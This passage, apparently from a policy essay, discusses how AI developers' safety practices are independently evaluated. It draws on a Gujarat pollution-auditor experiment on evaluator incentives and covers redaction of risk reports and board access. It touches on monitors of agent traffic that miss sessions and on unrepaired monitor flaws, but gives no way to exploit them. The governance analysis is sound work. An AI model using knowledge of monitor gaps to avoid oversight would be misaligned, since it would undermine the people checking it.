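Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a first step but notes that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a serious gap if OpenAI wants the agreements to count towards the Accord, which calls for an outside assessment of whether controls are "operating as intended". A second METR review, of OpenAI's monitoring, would come closer to such an assessment, but in November METR and OpenAI had not agreed on its scope.

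### An experiment with pollution auditors in India

Nobody has run an experiment on the incentives of AI evaluators. The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from a study of factories in Gujarat, India, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and sent the results to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor, paid the fee, and could hire someone else the next year.

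The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and divided 473 plants at random into two groups of roughly equal size. One group continued as before. For the other, they changed four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random selection of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
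4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as you would expect if they were invented.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount. The plants that had polluted the most made the largest cuts.

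Some auditors worked in both groups in the same year, and they reported more honestly at plants the researchers had assigned them to than at plants that had hired them. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, because the auditors and their equipment were the same.

### What carries over to AI

There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did, and METR volunteers far more about its compromises than a dishonest reviewer would. The lesson that carries over best from Gujarat is that choosing honest people isn't enough. An evaluator whose next job depends on the company it is judging has a reason to be lenient, whether by changing a number or softening a paragraph.

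Paying evaluators from a central fund would help with Accenture, which Anthropic pays. It would do little for METR, which has no fee to lose but needs access. For evaluators like METR, the equivalent reform would be a right of access that the company can't withdraw after a bad report. California's experts suggested that the state assign evaluations, and this would work best if the evaluators also had that right.

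Random assignment is also harder when there are few evaluators. Gujarat had many auditors who could take the same measurements, but Goodfire and Apollo do different work, so choosing between them at random could send the wrong specialist. A public body could still pick from a short list of qualified evaluators without asking which one the developer prefers.

Repeat measurements would need to be more frequent in a small field, where each reviewer files few reports. Suppose an auditor files a false report every time, and a second team rechecks 10 percent of reports and always detects the false ones. An auditor who files 20 reports a year has an 88 percent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9^20). An AI evaluator who completes three reviews a year has only a 27 percent chance. The second team would have to recheck about half of the evaluator's reviews to raise that to 88 percent.

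A second team also needs something it can measure again. It could recalculate the share of agent traffic that a monitor covers if the company keeps the logs and the old version of the monitor. A judgement that a risk is "very low" is harder to check because there is no true value to compare it with. A public body that adopted the Gujarat method should therefore start with measurable facts, such as coverage, response times and rates of missed alerts.

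The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment's results don't show how much each one contributed. The plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because a regulator could punish them, but an AI developer's board can ignore such reports.

### The case for secrecy

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly defended redaction after METR published its findings about the company's research. He acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what is driving the speedup in Anthropic's AI development are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement.

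This argument is sound for training methods. A competitor could copy a method as soon as it was published, and a director or a member of the public can judge a risk without knowing the method. A similar argument supports keeping an unrepaired flaw in a monitor out of a public report, since attackers would read the report too.

Thieves also target evaluators. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by codename. Even so, in 2026 attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and they later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer could reasonably worry about a small non-profit holding copies of its most valuable files, and the rule that devices never leave the building is an easy way to address that worry.

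The case for keeping information secret is much weaker when it shows that a control failed. Once a company has repaired a monitor, a competitor gains little from learning that it used to miss 20 percent of sessions, though the information may embarrass the company or interest someone suing it. But the same managers decide what is secret and what is merely embarrassing. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information about a model's risks can overlap with valuable intellectual property, and that this leads to arguments.

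### A full report for the board and a redacted one for the public

Most arguments for secrecy are about competitors and attackers, so they are a poor reason to keep a report from the company's own directors. Directors already have a legal duty to protect the company's secrets, and they routinely see its finances and unreleased products. The instructions for exploiting a flaw can stay in an annex for engineers. A director with ties to a competitor could step aside when the board discusses the report.

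Giving the committee the full report and the public a redacted one would therefore meet most of the companies' concerns. Anthropic took a step in this direction with its February risk report. It showed METR the unredacted text, and METR's public review covered the redactions as well as the argument. The committee could go further by getting both versions, with every redaction marked and management's reason beside it. Directors would then notice if managers had hidden an embarrassing number by calling it a trade secret.

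For the public version, Apollo's terms are a good minimum. A reviewer should be able to state that information is missing, what kind it is, and whether the conclusion still stands without it. If the company and the reviewer disagree about a redaction, someone other than management should decide. The committee could do this, although directors have their own reasons to protect the company's reputation. An independent expert bound by confidentiality would be more convincing to outsiders.

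The arrangement would be less effective at Meta or xAI, where the chief executive can replace directors who object. Outsiders would also have to trust that the directors had read the report and acted on it. They would have better reason to trust this if a regulator received the full version, but in Illinois even the state will receive only the redacted copy.

Even a full report can't contain evidence that the reviewer never saw. If OpenAI had not supplied the missing Hugging Face transcripts, for example, no rule about redactions would have brought them to the board. The record of refused and delayed requests is therefore especially important in the directors' copy, because directors, unlike reviewers, can order managers to comply.
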